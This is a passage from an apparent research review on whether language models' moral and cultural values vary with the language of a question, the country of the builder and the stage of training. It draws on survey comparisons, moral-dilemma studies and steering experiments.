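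### Whether advice should match local opinion

Jeripity Venkata treats a gap between advice and local opinion as a risk to cultural diversity. People with family problems have traditionally asked relatives, friends or a priest, whose advice differs from place to place. If hundreds of millions of people instead consult a few models with similar values, the advice may nudge them all in the same direction. This can happen even if none of the answers is bad. Advice to put one's own career first may suit many people, but if everyone receives it, a way of life that depends on children staying near their parents could become harder to maintain.

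Some evidence supports the first step of this argument, that models give similar advice to different people. Huang, Qin and colleagues found almost no difference between American and Chinese models. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgements varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between countries. These studies provide no evidence for the second step, that such advice changes how people live, because none of them followed up the people who received it.

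The main reply to the argument is that local majorities can support unequal treatment. *PLURAL* (2026) presents a dataset for training models on the values of survey respondents. If a respondent strongly agreed that men have more right to jobs than women, the software that produced the dataset wrote text justifying that view. *PLURAL* says this was to avoid imposing its creators' own values, and it leaves such conflicts to others. A model trained on this text might match a country's opinion more closely but give women there worse advice.

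In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tried to measure this conflict. Five older models answered World Values Survey questions, and three models then judged whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table also shows how strongly each model's similarity to a country correlated with that country being Western.

| Model | Correlation with being Western | Answers judged to violate human rights (per cent) |
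|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 |

BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, was the least Western model and had the most violations. It agreed, for example, that a man who can't father children "is not a real man". Zhou and colleagues conclude that making models more culturally representative may also make them more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs.

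The numbers give this conclusion only weak support. GPT-3.5 was the most Western model by this measure, but its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's. GPT-3.5 also had the highest rate (16.7 per cent) when Zhou and colleagues used the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The judges disagreed with the researchers' verdicts on about 9 per cent of a sample, more than twice the difference between the best and worst models. Some of the supposed violations were not moral views. For example, two models said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for office, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

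Random answers can distort a model's apparent culture in value surveys, and they could also explain some of BLOOM's violations. A model that picks options at random will sometimes agree with discriminatory statements without having learned them from any culture.

But the objection to matching local majorities doesn't depend on these percentages. One of the survey's questions is whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91 per cent of New Zealanders but only 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. A model that gave the typical Tajik answer would match local opinion more closely, but few people would call that an improvement.

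Matching the majority can also fail the person asking. The woman whose husband wants her to stop working already knows what her family thinks. If the model supports the family's view because most people in her country would, it gives other people's opinions more weight than her own. National averages are also a crude guide to a culture. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that they turn something varied and changing into a fixed stereotype. Borah and colleagues found disagreement among people judging their own countries, which supports this objection.

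These replies don't justify every individualist answer. Human rights give a reason to reject wife-beating and unequal access to jobs, but they don't settle whether an eldest child should move abroad or whether someone should miss a religious festival for a conference. On such questions, a model that always encourages independence favours one reasonable way of life over another. It could instead explain what the user and the family would give up with each choice, and ask how much each of those losses matters to the user.

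Advice that differs from a survey average isn't necessarily wrong for the people who receive it. Jeripity Venkata recommends that native speakers from each culture score the answers. They could also say whether they would want such advice, and whether it overlooks anything that someone in their country would have to consider.

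## Changing the language of the question or the country where the model was built

Researchers have mostly measured the values of American models by asking them questions in English. If the answers look American, the cause could be either the language or the builder. To test the variation claim, researchers can ask one model the same questions in two languages, which keeps the builder constant. They can also ask the same questions of models from different countries. They often treat this second comparison as a test of the source claim, assuming that a Chinese company's model has learned mostly from Chinese text.

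In the car dilemmas, changing the language of the question changed models' answers, but the changes did not match the preferences of that language's speakers. Cultural psychologists have clearer expectations of how Chinese and English speakers differ on other tasks.

### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave the same seven psychological tests in Chinese and English to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, built by the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times in each language. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that both models gave more weight to relationships and the group in Chinese, and more to the individual in English.

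Four of the tests measured this difference directly. In three, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). In the fourth, they chose a pair of circles to represent a person and someone else, such as a relative or colleague. Both models chose circles that overlapped more when the question was in Chinese.

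The other three tests measured whether the models focused on context or on individual things and formal rules.

| Test | Tendency in Chinese | Tendency in English |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why someone behaved in a certain way | The situation | The person's character |
| Judging the argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy | Rejecting it as implausible | Accepting it as logically valid |
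| Predicting change, such as whether two fighting kindergarteners will become lovers as adults | Change more likely | Change less likely |

The language also affected business advice. When asked to recommend a slogan for an insurance company, GPT leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" in English. Adding "You are an average person born and living in China" to an English prompt brought the answers close to those in Chinese.

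These results support the variation claim for individualism as well as for moral judgements in general. They also suggest that the language of the question matters more than the country where the model was built, because an American model and a Chinese one shifted in the same direction when the language changed.

The size of the shift is less clear. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that their effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Behavioral scientists usually measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers. In a human study, the spread comes from differences between people, but repeated runs of one model may hardly differ. Suppose a model's average rating is 4.2 in Chinese and 4.0 in English. If its answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect size is 1, which psychologists would call large. If the standard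 deviation were 1, which is more typical of people, the effect size would be 0.2, which they would call small.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, report that Lu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers especially alike. They also object that each test had only 4 to 12 items, and that Lu and colleagues did not release them. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four similar experiments and tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. The language of the prompt had no significant overall effect in any experiment. A few models shifted, but in different directions. On a seven-point scale for the causes of behaviour, Qwen3's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 were about 0.18 points lower.

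But the replication differs from the original in ways that could have hidden an effect. In their summary, Sun and Wang say they told models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in the experiment on the causes of behaviour. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it should remove most of the difference between languages. Another experiment was meant to cover the three tests of collectivism, but its published example measures an expectation of change instead, by asking how likely two people in conflict are to improve their relationship. Models also had to choose the neutral rating whenever a scenario lacked detail. Sun and Wang show that the original finding doesn't extend easily to new models and items, but not that it was wrong about the two models it covered.

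### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Asking a question in Chinese usually changes two things, because the model both reads the question and writes its reasoning in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

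They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Software translated each set into the other language. Nine models then judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. For each model, Li and colleagues calculated

effect of reasoning language = ½ × (|Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)|)

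where Y is the percentage of verdicts against the person telling the story. The first letter in brackets is the language of the story and the second is the language of the reasoning, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of the story's language is the same calculation with the roles exchanged.

Changing the reasoning language shifted the percentage of harsh verdicts by 7.2 points on average for the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 points for the Chinese ones. Changing the story language shifted it by only 3.5 and 3.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language is the dominant factor.

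That is true of a model's overall severity, but not of individual verdicts. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas. Changing the story language turns ten harsh verdicts lenient and ten lenient ones harsh, while changing the reasoning language turns 14 harsh verdicts lenient and six lenient ones harsh. Each change reverses 20 verdicts, but only the second changes the percentage of harsh verdicts, lowering it by eight points. The real results were similar. For five of the nine models, the two changes reversed roughly equal numbers of verdicts in both sets of dilemmas. For the other four, changing the story language reversed clearly more verdicts in the Chinese set. Changing either language may therefore change the verdict a person gets on a single dilemma.

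Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. The 95 per cent interval for the average drop in harsh verdicts was 1.1 to 10.6 points. But the models' moral priorities hardly changed. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority influenced each model's verdicts, and the rankings of these considerations correlated at 0.88 on average across language conditions. A model that took on a more collectivist morality in Chinese should have changed its priorities, for instance by giving more weight to loyalty.

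The leniency might still match a difference between Chinese and English speakers, but Li and colleagues did not have them judge the same dilemmas. A change of language can also alter people's moral judgements without a change of culture. Li and colleagues note that bilingual people often judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language, and tend to favour the greater good more.

The reasoning effect also has several possible causes. The instruction "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" gives the model an identity as well as a language. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, so the models may have deliberated less. Some Chinese models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models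 that mostly reasoned in the requested language, the reasoning effect for the Chinese dilemmas was 1.6 times the story effect, compared with about twice the story effect across all nine models.

Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reason in Chinese even when told to. Such a model may work out its answer in English even when the question is in Chinese. Studies that change only the language of the question could therefore underestimate how much a model's answers depend on language.

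### The moral of a story in 14 languages

Verdicts can show only limited cultural differences, since a model can only condemn or excuse. The lesson someone draws from a story can vary much more. For example, a reader of Aesop's fable about the ant that refuses to share its food with the grasshopper might conclude that hard work pays off, or that those with plenty should share.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, chose one novel from each of 14 countries and translated a summary of each into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, giving 588 in all. Seven models also wrote morals, answering as native speakers from the same countries. Software scored how similar any two morals were in meaning.

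On average, the morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were more similar to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. But the models' morals varied less from language to language than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper conclude that the models flatten cultural differences.

The human results make that conclusion less certain. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if they wrote in different languages and 0.43 if they wrote in the same one, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Nearly all the variation among people was therefore between individuals rather than between languages, so a model that always gave the same moral would look too uniform even if language made no difference to people. Testing whether the models lacked cultural variation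 in particular would require several morals from each model in each language, and Wu and Piper collected only one.

The values in the morals were not distinctively Western either. Both leading models emphasised security and benevolence, which were already common in the human morals, and underplayed rarer values such as power and pleasure. Benevolence usually ranks near the top in every culture and power near the bottom, so on this task the models seem to have favoured values that most people share. In every comparison, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own culture.

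### Chinese and American models on the same questions

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of models built in different countries. It tested ten models from American companies, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE, Kimi and GLM. The Chinese government requires models built in China to embody socialist values, so there was some reason to expect the two groups to differ.

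Haslett and colleagues gave the models two questionnaires. Respondents to the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, rate how well statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The second consisted of the 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in English and in Chinese, with an American identity, a Chinese identity or none.

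The researchers measured the similarity between a model and a person as the correlation between their ratings, which ranges from −1 to 1. This measure ignores differences in the average and spread of the ratings, so someone who rates three actions 2, 4 and 6 has a similarity of 1 with someone who rates them 6, 7 and 8. A model with a high similarity to Americans therefore ranks actions much as they do, but it may be far more permissive overall.

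| | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 36 | 19 |
| Chinese respondents | 517 | 2,808 |
| American respondents | 515 | 2,357 |
| Average lean towards Americans (difference in similarity) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| How much smaller the lean was in Chinese models | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Gain in similarity from matching the person's language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
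| Gain in similarity from matching the person's nationality | 0.014 | 0.038 |

Every model the researchers could score answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. Some models refused certain survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. On the survey, the average lean towards Americans was about 0.32 for the American models and 0.29 for the Chinese ones, so the country where a model was built made a real but very small difference.

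Support for the claim about variation is similarly limited. Asking in Chinese and assigning a Chinese identity both moved the models closer to Chinese people, but the two gains add up to only 0.08 on the survey, much less than the lean of 0.30.

The survey is better evidence of an American lean than the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. On the questionnaire, even the average answers of the Chinese respondents were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. On the survey, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese people, as expected. Some of the models' apparent American lean on the questionnaire may therefore come from Americans' answers being easier to match, but not all of it, since every model leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

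Haslett and colleagues also removed questions to see which ones caused the models' lean toward American answers. On the moral questionnaire, statements about care accounted for about a third of the lean, because models and Americans rated them highly and Chinese people didn't. On the survey, no single question dominated. Removing the question about homosexuality reduced the lean by about a tenth, and removing those about corporal punishment and casual sex had slightly smaller effects. The models thus resemble Americans mainly on harm and personal freedom. None of the questions is about whether to save more people, so the study doesn't show that Chinese models share Americans' preferences in the car dilemmas.

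### Why another study found collectivist Chinese models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*. They gave four older models 472 moral choices, all in Chinese, and ranked the principles behind the models' answers. Respecting individual wishes ranked high in the answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, while public safety and social order ranked high in ERNIE's. Liu and colleagues call the first pattern individualist and the second collectivist.

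The study's only human participants were 30 Chinese university students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the supposedly individualist models, made choices most like the students' choices, while the Chinese model ChatGLM's ranking of moral principles was closest to theirs. Liu and colleagues describe the participants only as a sample of Chinese students, and suggest that ChatGLM's ranking matched theirs because of a shared culture. Haslett and colleagues, however, say that Liu and colleagues used the students as a stand-in for Westerners.

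Researchers cannot check either reading with data from only one group of people. For example, model X might have a similarity of 0.5 to Chinese students and 0.7 to Americans, while model Y has similarities of 0.4 and 0.3. X would look more Chinese than Y in a study of the students alone, but adding the Americans would show that X is closer to them and that only Y is closer to the Chinese students. The students may also represent China poorly, because young, educated people often differ from the rest of their country. A national sample could have matched the models much less well.

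Another difference is that Liu and colleagues compared models with one another, while Haslett and colleagues asked which population each model was closer to. A Chinese model can be more collectivist than an American model and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The small difference between models from different builders on the World Values Survey is consistent with this.

Some of Liu and colleagues' evidence for collectivism may have nothing to do with values. They took a lack of firmness as a sign of Chinese culture, which they associate with moderation. ChatGLM rated 43 per cent of its choices "not very certain", while Gemini rated 89 per cent of its choices extremely certain. But ChatGLM and ERNIE may have been weaker models that handled the questions poorly, since they were also the least consistent when the researchers asked whether a term such as "loud shouting" was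 moral and then asked about its negation. The rankings also left out every choice a model rated as uncertain, so ChatGLM's ranking is based on little more than half of its choices.

A similar problem affects *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025), which compared DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on a 40-item values questionnaire. Segerer expected DeepSeek to rate other people's welfare higher and power and achievement lower, in line with a collectivist culture. DeepSeek did not differ on welfare. On power and achievement, its odds of giving a higher rating were about an eighth of what its other answers would predict, but the 95 per cent interval is very wide, from 0.5 to 91 per cent of the predicted odds.

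DeepSeek's explanations suggest another reason for the low ratings. When asked whether it resembled someone who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini gave much the same explanation but still chose "a little like me". The models may have differed only in how literally they interpreted a question written for people. The study also had no human sample. Power ranks low in most cultures, so a low rating for it is weak evidence of Chinese values.

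### Regional models and where their text comes from

Models built for a particular region don't reliably match its people better than global models do. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how much closer models' answers came to real survey results when the prompt mentioned an Arabic-speaking country. Jais, an Arabic model from the United Arab Emirates, did worse than all four global models. When Jais was asked to forecast how people there would answer, its answers moved slightly further from the survey results, by 0.022, whereas GPT-5.4's moved closer. But another regional model came slightly closer to Russians' answers than GPT-5.4 did when both played the part of a Russian.

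In *Computational Orientalism* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that six models made for Indian languages were no closer to Indian values than Western models were. The average American's answers were closer to Indians' answers than those of any of the six models.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore with those of general models, regional models and models that developers had tuned to a culture. Telling the models to answer as a member of the culture brought all three kinds closer to people's values. Even then, the models were much further from the full human sample than small random groups of its members were.

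The study also shows why it is hard to match a model to a single set of national values. Age groups, sexes and other groups within a culture differed almost as much as the four cultures did from one another (0.31 and 0.35 on the same measure). The models' answers were usually closer to what participants believed their community expected than to what they personally valued. A regional model might therefore learn a culture's public image from its text without learning what most people there think.

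None of this refutes the source claim, because the country where a model was built is weak evidence of what text it learned from. Some regional models are foreign models with extra training. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) lists several that started from a global model and then learned from local text, including the Polish model Bielik and the Greek model Llama-Krikri. Llama-Krikri started from Meta's Llama, so it had already learned from the text Meta used to train Llama.

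Training from scratch doesn't solve the problem, since companies everywhere collect text from the same internet. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text online is in English. Companies can also train a new model on an older model's answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT, in which case DeepSeek could have picked up GPT's values even from answers written in Chinese. Developers in different countries may also use similar methods to make their models harmless, which would by itself raise the models' scores for care. Outsiders can't yet tell which of these explanations is right.

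American models also learn from Chinese sources. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in training data. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is better evidence that training sources shape answers than any comparison of builders, because it connects particular text with a particular change in answers. However, those answers concern politics, not family duty or the value of a life.

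The country where a model was built may still matter in some cases. *Computational Orientalism* also cites a study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot each followed the norms of their home country. It suggests that origin matters only when the training text is largely cut off from Western sources, which is impossible for a model that has learned English. That would reconcile the findings on ERNIE Bot and the Indian models. But ERNIE 4.5 was among the Chinese models that leaned towards Americans in the larger comparison, so either Baidu's training text has changed or the earlier result depended on the questions.

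## Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training

Researchers often explain a model's Western leaning by the text it learned from. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*) found that GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture to people who asked in other languages, and attributed this to the predominance of English in the training data. But post-training could produce the same leaning. Some developers publish versions of a model from between training stages. Comparing these versions can show when a leaning appears, so it tests the training-text explanation more directly than comparing languages or developers does.

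### What each stage could change

In pretraining, a model learns from millions of authors who disagree with one another. To predict the next word of a Nigerian sermon or a Swedish newspaper column, it must learn something about what each writer would say. A base model can therefore tend to write like the most common kinds of author and still continue a text as many other kinds would.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations. The model still learns by predicting text, but now it learns to sound like one kind of speaker. If most of the sample answers sound like a tactful American professional, the model will tend to answer that way too, whatever else it learned in pretraining.

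Next comes preference optimization, which makes the kind of answer that raters choose more probable. One common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In theory, it changes the odds of one answer against another as follows:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a model advises someone to take a job abroad 60 per cent of the time and to stay near their parents 40 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 1.5. If three raters in four prefer the first answer, the raters' odds are 3. With β at 0.5, the new odds are 1.5 × 3², or 13.5, so the model recommends the job 93 per cent of the time. A moderate preference among raters has become a nearly fixed answer.

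Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Sometimes a program checks the answer and assigns the reward, as with a maths problem. Rewards of this kind have no obvious connection with family duty or the value of a life, but they could indirectly affect how the model answers questions about these topics, for example by changing how it reasons.

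### From Llama 3.1 to Tulu 3

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed one model through all these stages. It began as the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Another group of developers post-trained it to make Tulu 3 and published a version after each stage. Ziaei gave each version descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents and asked it to predict their answers to six questions. Each description was about 60 words long and included the person's age, country, religion and position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The test covered 10,000 answers from 12 countries.

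Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured how varied the predictions were:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the predictions / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated this ratio for each question in each country and averaged the results. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. The WEIRD countries in the table are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

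| Version | Exactly right (per cent) | Spread ratio, all countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference optimization | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about half the spread of the model's predictions and hardly improved their accuracy. The gap between WEIRD and other countries appeared at the same stage, and the later stages changed little. Meta's post-trained version of the same base model had a spread ratio of 0.71, so two separate post-training efforts narrowed the predictions considerably.

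These ratios describe variation within countries, not between them. A model that predicted one answer for every Nigerian and another for every German would preserve a national difference but lose all the disagreement within each country. On one question, differences between countries disappeared too. GPT-4o and a version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei trained further on survey answers both predicted that all 1,544 respondents would say a man is never justified in beating his wife. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never".

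The base model's wide spread doesn't prove that it represented Nigerians better, because random answers can also produce a ratio above 1. Nigerians' answers about wife-beating had a standard deviation of 1.99, while picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random gives about 2.87, a ratio of 1.44. The base model's predictions were also further from the truth on average than those of the Tulu 3 versions, as one would expect if some of the base model's predictions were noise. Such noise could have hidden a gap that already existed between WEIRD and other countries.

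A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. Two people who fit the same description can give different answers, so a model that makes the best guess for each description will always vary less than people do. Ziaei estimates that such a model would have a ratio of about 0.31. The uneven loss of spread is more worrying than the loss itself, but it isn't inevitable, since the post-trained model Qwen 3.5 9B had almost the same ratio for WEIRD countries as for others.

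### Which countries a model mentions

Post-training also affects which cultures come up when the user names none. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, in 24 languages and told them to choose the place themselves. Eight finished models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise they favoured Japan and the United States. In English, Japan came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers.

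The researchers then compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They counted the countries each model mentioned and measured how evenly it spread its mentions among them, from 0 (all for one country) to 1 (the same number for each). Llama 3.1 70B mentioned 117 countries before post-training and 174 after, but its evenness fell from 0.79 to 0.65. A model can mention more countries and still give most of its mentions to a few, as when it names Japan 50 times, the United States 40 times and ten other countries once each.

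Evenness fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all but one Gemma model. For the OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, most of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and was at 0.64 after the final stage.

The United States was already prominent in the base models' answers, so its prominence probably comes partly from pretraining text. Post-training made the United States more prominent, but it did the same for Japan, which is hard to call a Western bias. Using Japan as an example also does not mean sharing Japanese values. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the base models only completed sentences, while the post-trained models also answered questions in conversation.

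### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

A finished model may have learned what people in a country think but decline to state it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models on 864 survey questions, using results from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They were most interested in 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. When a model refused to answer, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers at that moment. They scored both spoken and unspoken answers in the same way:

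match = 1 − |model's answer − national average| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On the sensitive questions, the unspoken answers averaged 0.718 and the spoken ones 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks cultural knowledge without erasing it. Results from the training stages of OLMo 3 32B support this. Its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 19 per cent after preference optimization and 36 per cent after reinforcement learning, but the answers it did give matched public opinion no worse than before.

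However, the difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the two figures cover different sets of answers. Models may refuse most often where public opinion is easiest to predict. An unspoken answer is also an average over all the options, so it rarely falls at an extreme, which could improve its score. But the researchers found no significant difference on less sensitive questions, where this measurement flaw should have had the same effect. When they widened the sensitive set to 222 questions, the difference in average scores disappeared, so the blocking seems to affect only a narrow range of subjects.

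Refusals also can't explain every mismatch. Models readily answered nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, but their answers differed from those of people in the region. The models learned the leaning in these answers, but they could have learned it at any stage of training.

### Tracing moral answers to training documents

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked for the source of models' moral answers in the training text. They first gave 13 models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two sets of questions were originally in English and one was in Chinese, and software translated these into the other languages. The fourth set contained dilemmas written in each language, which speakers of that language had judged.

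Scores measure agreement with people's judgements, from 0 to 1. On the fourth set, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Neither translation nor the use of English speakers' judgements as the standard for everyone can explain these differences. They fit the resemblance claim, but the models may also just be worse at processing Hindi. On the Chinese set, the models scored highest in Russian, which no theory of shared culture would predict.

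The models' reasoning varied less between languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used a second model to label the ethical theories in Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. This could help explain why some models favour the larger group in many languages, since a utilitarian would usually save more people. The labels are only moderately reliable, as one expert checked just 40 explanations.

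Farid and colleagues also tested whether the moral values of the people who judged the fourth set predicted a model's choices. How much those people cared about preventing harm did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and links with other values were few and inconsistent, which counts against the variation claim.

The search for sources used OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. A program checked which passages in the model's answers appeared word for word in the training documents. It covered 26,382 answers in English and about 7,000 in the other languages. About 3 per cent of the text in the English answers matched, and the figures for other languages were similarly low. Most of the matched text was in the model's intermediate reasoning, with only about 1 per cent in the final decision. Correct and incorrect judgements overlapped with the training text almost equally.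 Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalises from many sources rather than copying moral verdicts.

Many of the matched pages are unlikely sources of moral views. The pages most often matched to English answers included a management textbook, a debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog. Those for Chinese answers included essay-writing services, a video-game site and an article about a restaurant's design. Eight of the ten pages most often matched to Arabic answers were in English.

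The matches are weak evidence about sources because the program searched only for shared wording. A model might learn from thousands of advice columns that adults should choose their own partners, then say so in words that none of the columns used, and the search would find no match. But it would count phrases repeated from the question, or stock instructions about answer format. The settings also capped the density of matches at 0.05, so the program may not have been able to report a much higher overlap.

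The search also doesn't show which stage mattered most. About 96 per cent of the documents matched to English answers came from pretraining, but pretraining text is so much larger than post-training text that it would supply most of the matches even if it had little influence on moral views. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a document caused an answer. Their results neither confirm nor refute the source claim.

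### Changing a model's values on purpose

If a little extra training can change a model's moral leaning, developers don't need different pretraining text to produce different values, and ordinary post-training could have had a similar effect.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used very little data to make a model better at predicting people's answers. They asked models how important God is to 63 types of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The five types that the Polish model Bielik predicted worst were all American. The researchers trained it on 1,180 typical answers from these groups to questions about other subjects, such as politics and the family. The training took under 14 minutes and reduced the mismatch by 16.8 per cent.

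The worst predictions were now for older Chinese people. A general shift towards religious answers could explain both results, since Americans rate the importance of God at 6.7 out of 10 on average and Chinese people rate it at 2.8. The model may have learned to predict more religious answers for people in general, without learning much about Americans in particular.

More data doesn't solve the problem. After Ziaei trained the preference-optimized version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 survey answers, the model was better at predicting the most common answer but worse at representing people who gave other answers. Its exact predictions rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, while its spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria the ratio was only 0.11.

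Stories may teach cultural differences better than surveys do. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained separate versions of three models for ten cultures, then tested how well each version could tell which texts annotators in each culture had found offensive. Their measure of distinctiveness was

distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own version / best score of any version)

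For Llama 3.1 8B, distinctiveness was 0.76 after training on survey answers alone and 0.89 after adding short scenarios about local customs. For example, a survey records that people value respect for elders, while a scenario shows what that respect requires at a formal dinner.

The evidence for stories is weaker than the Llama result suggests. The other two models gained only 0.02, and adding Wikipedia articles to the mixture brought Llama back to 0.76. The distinctiveness measure is also flawed, because if all ten versions were identical, each culture's own version would tie for best and the score would be a perfect 1. Judging offensive language is a narrow test of values.

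Researchers can also change a model's answers without retraining it. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) worked with the activations of three small models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They wrote everyday dilemmas with two opposing answers, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The average difference between a model's activations for one kind of answer and for the other gave them a direction, which they then added to its activations:

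new activations = old activations + α × direction

where α sets the strength of the change. This moved the models across the Inglehart–Welzel map, and it usually brought them closest to a country's real position when the prompt also described that country's values. But the two axes didn't move separately. A push along one also moved the model along the other, by 72 to 81 per cent as much on average. The axes are correlated among countries too, at 0.47, so the models may have learned from text that secular societies tend to value self-expression.

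The direction had its strongest effects in a few middle layers of each model. This shows where in the network an intervention can influence values, but not when in training the values arose. All three models had already gone through post-training. If the same direction had the same effect in their base versions, the direction would probably have come from pretraining.

### Training text or post-training

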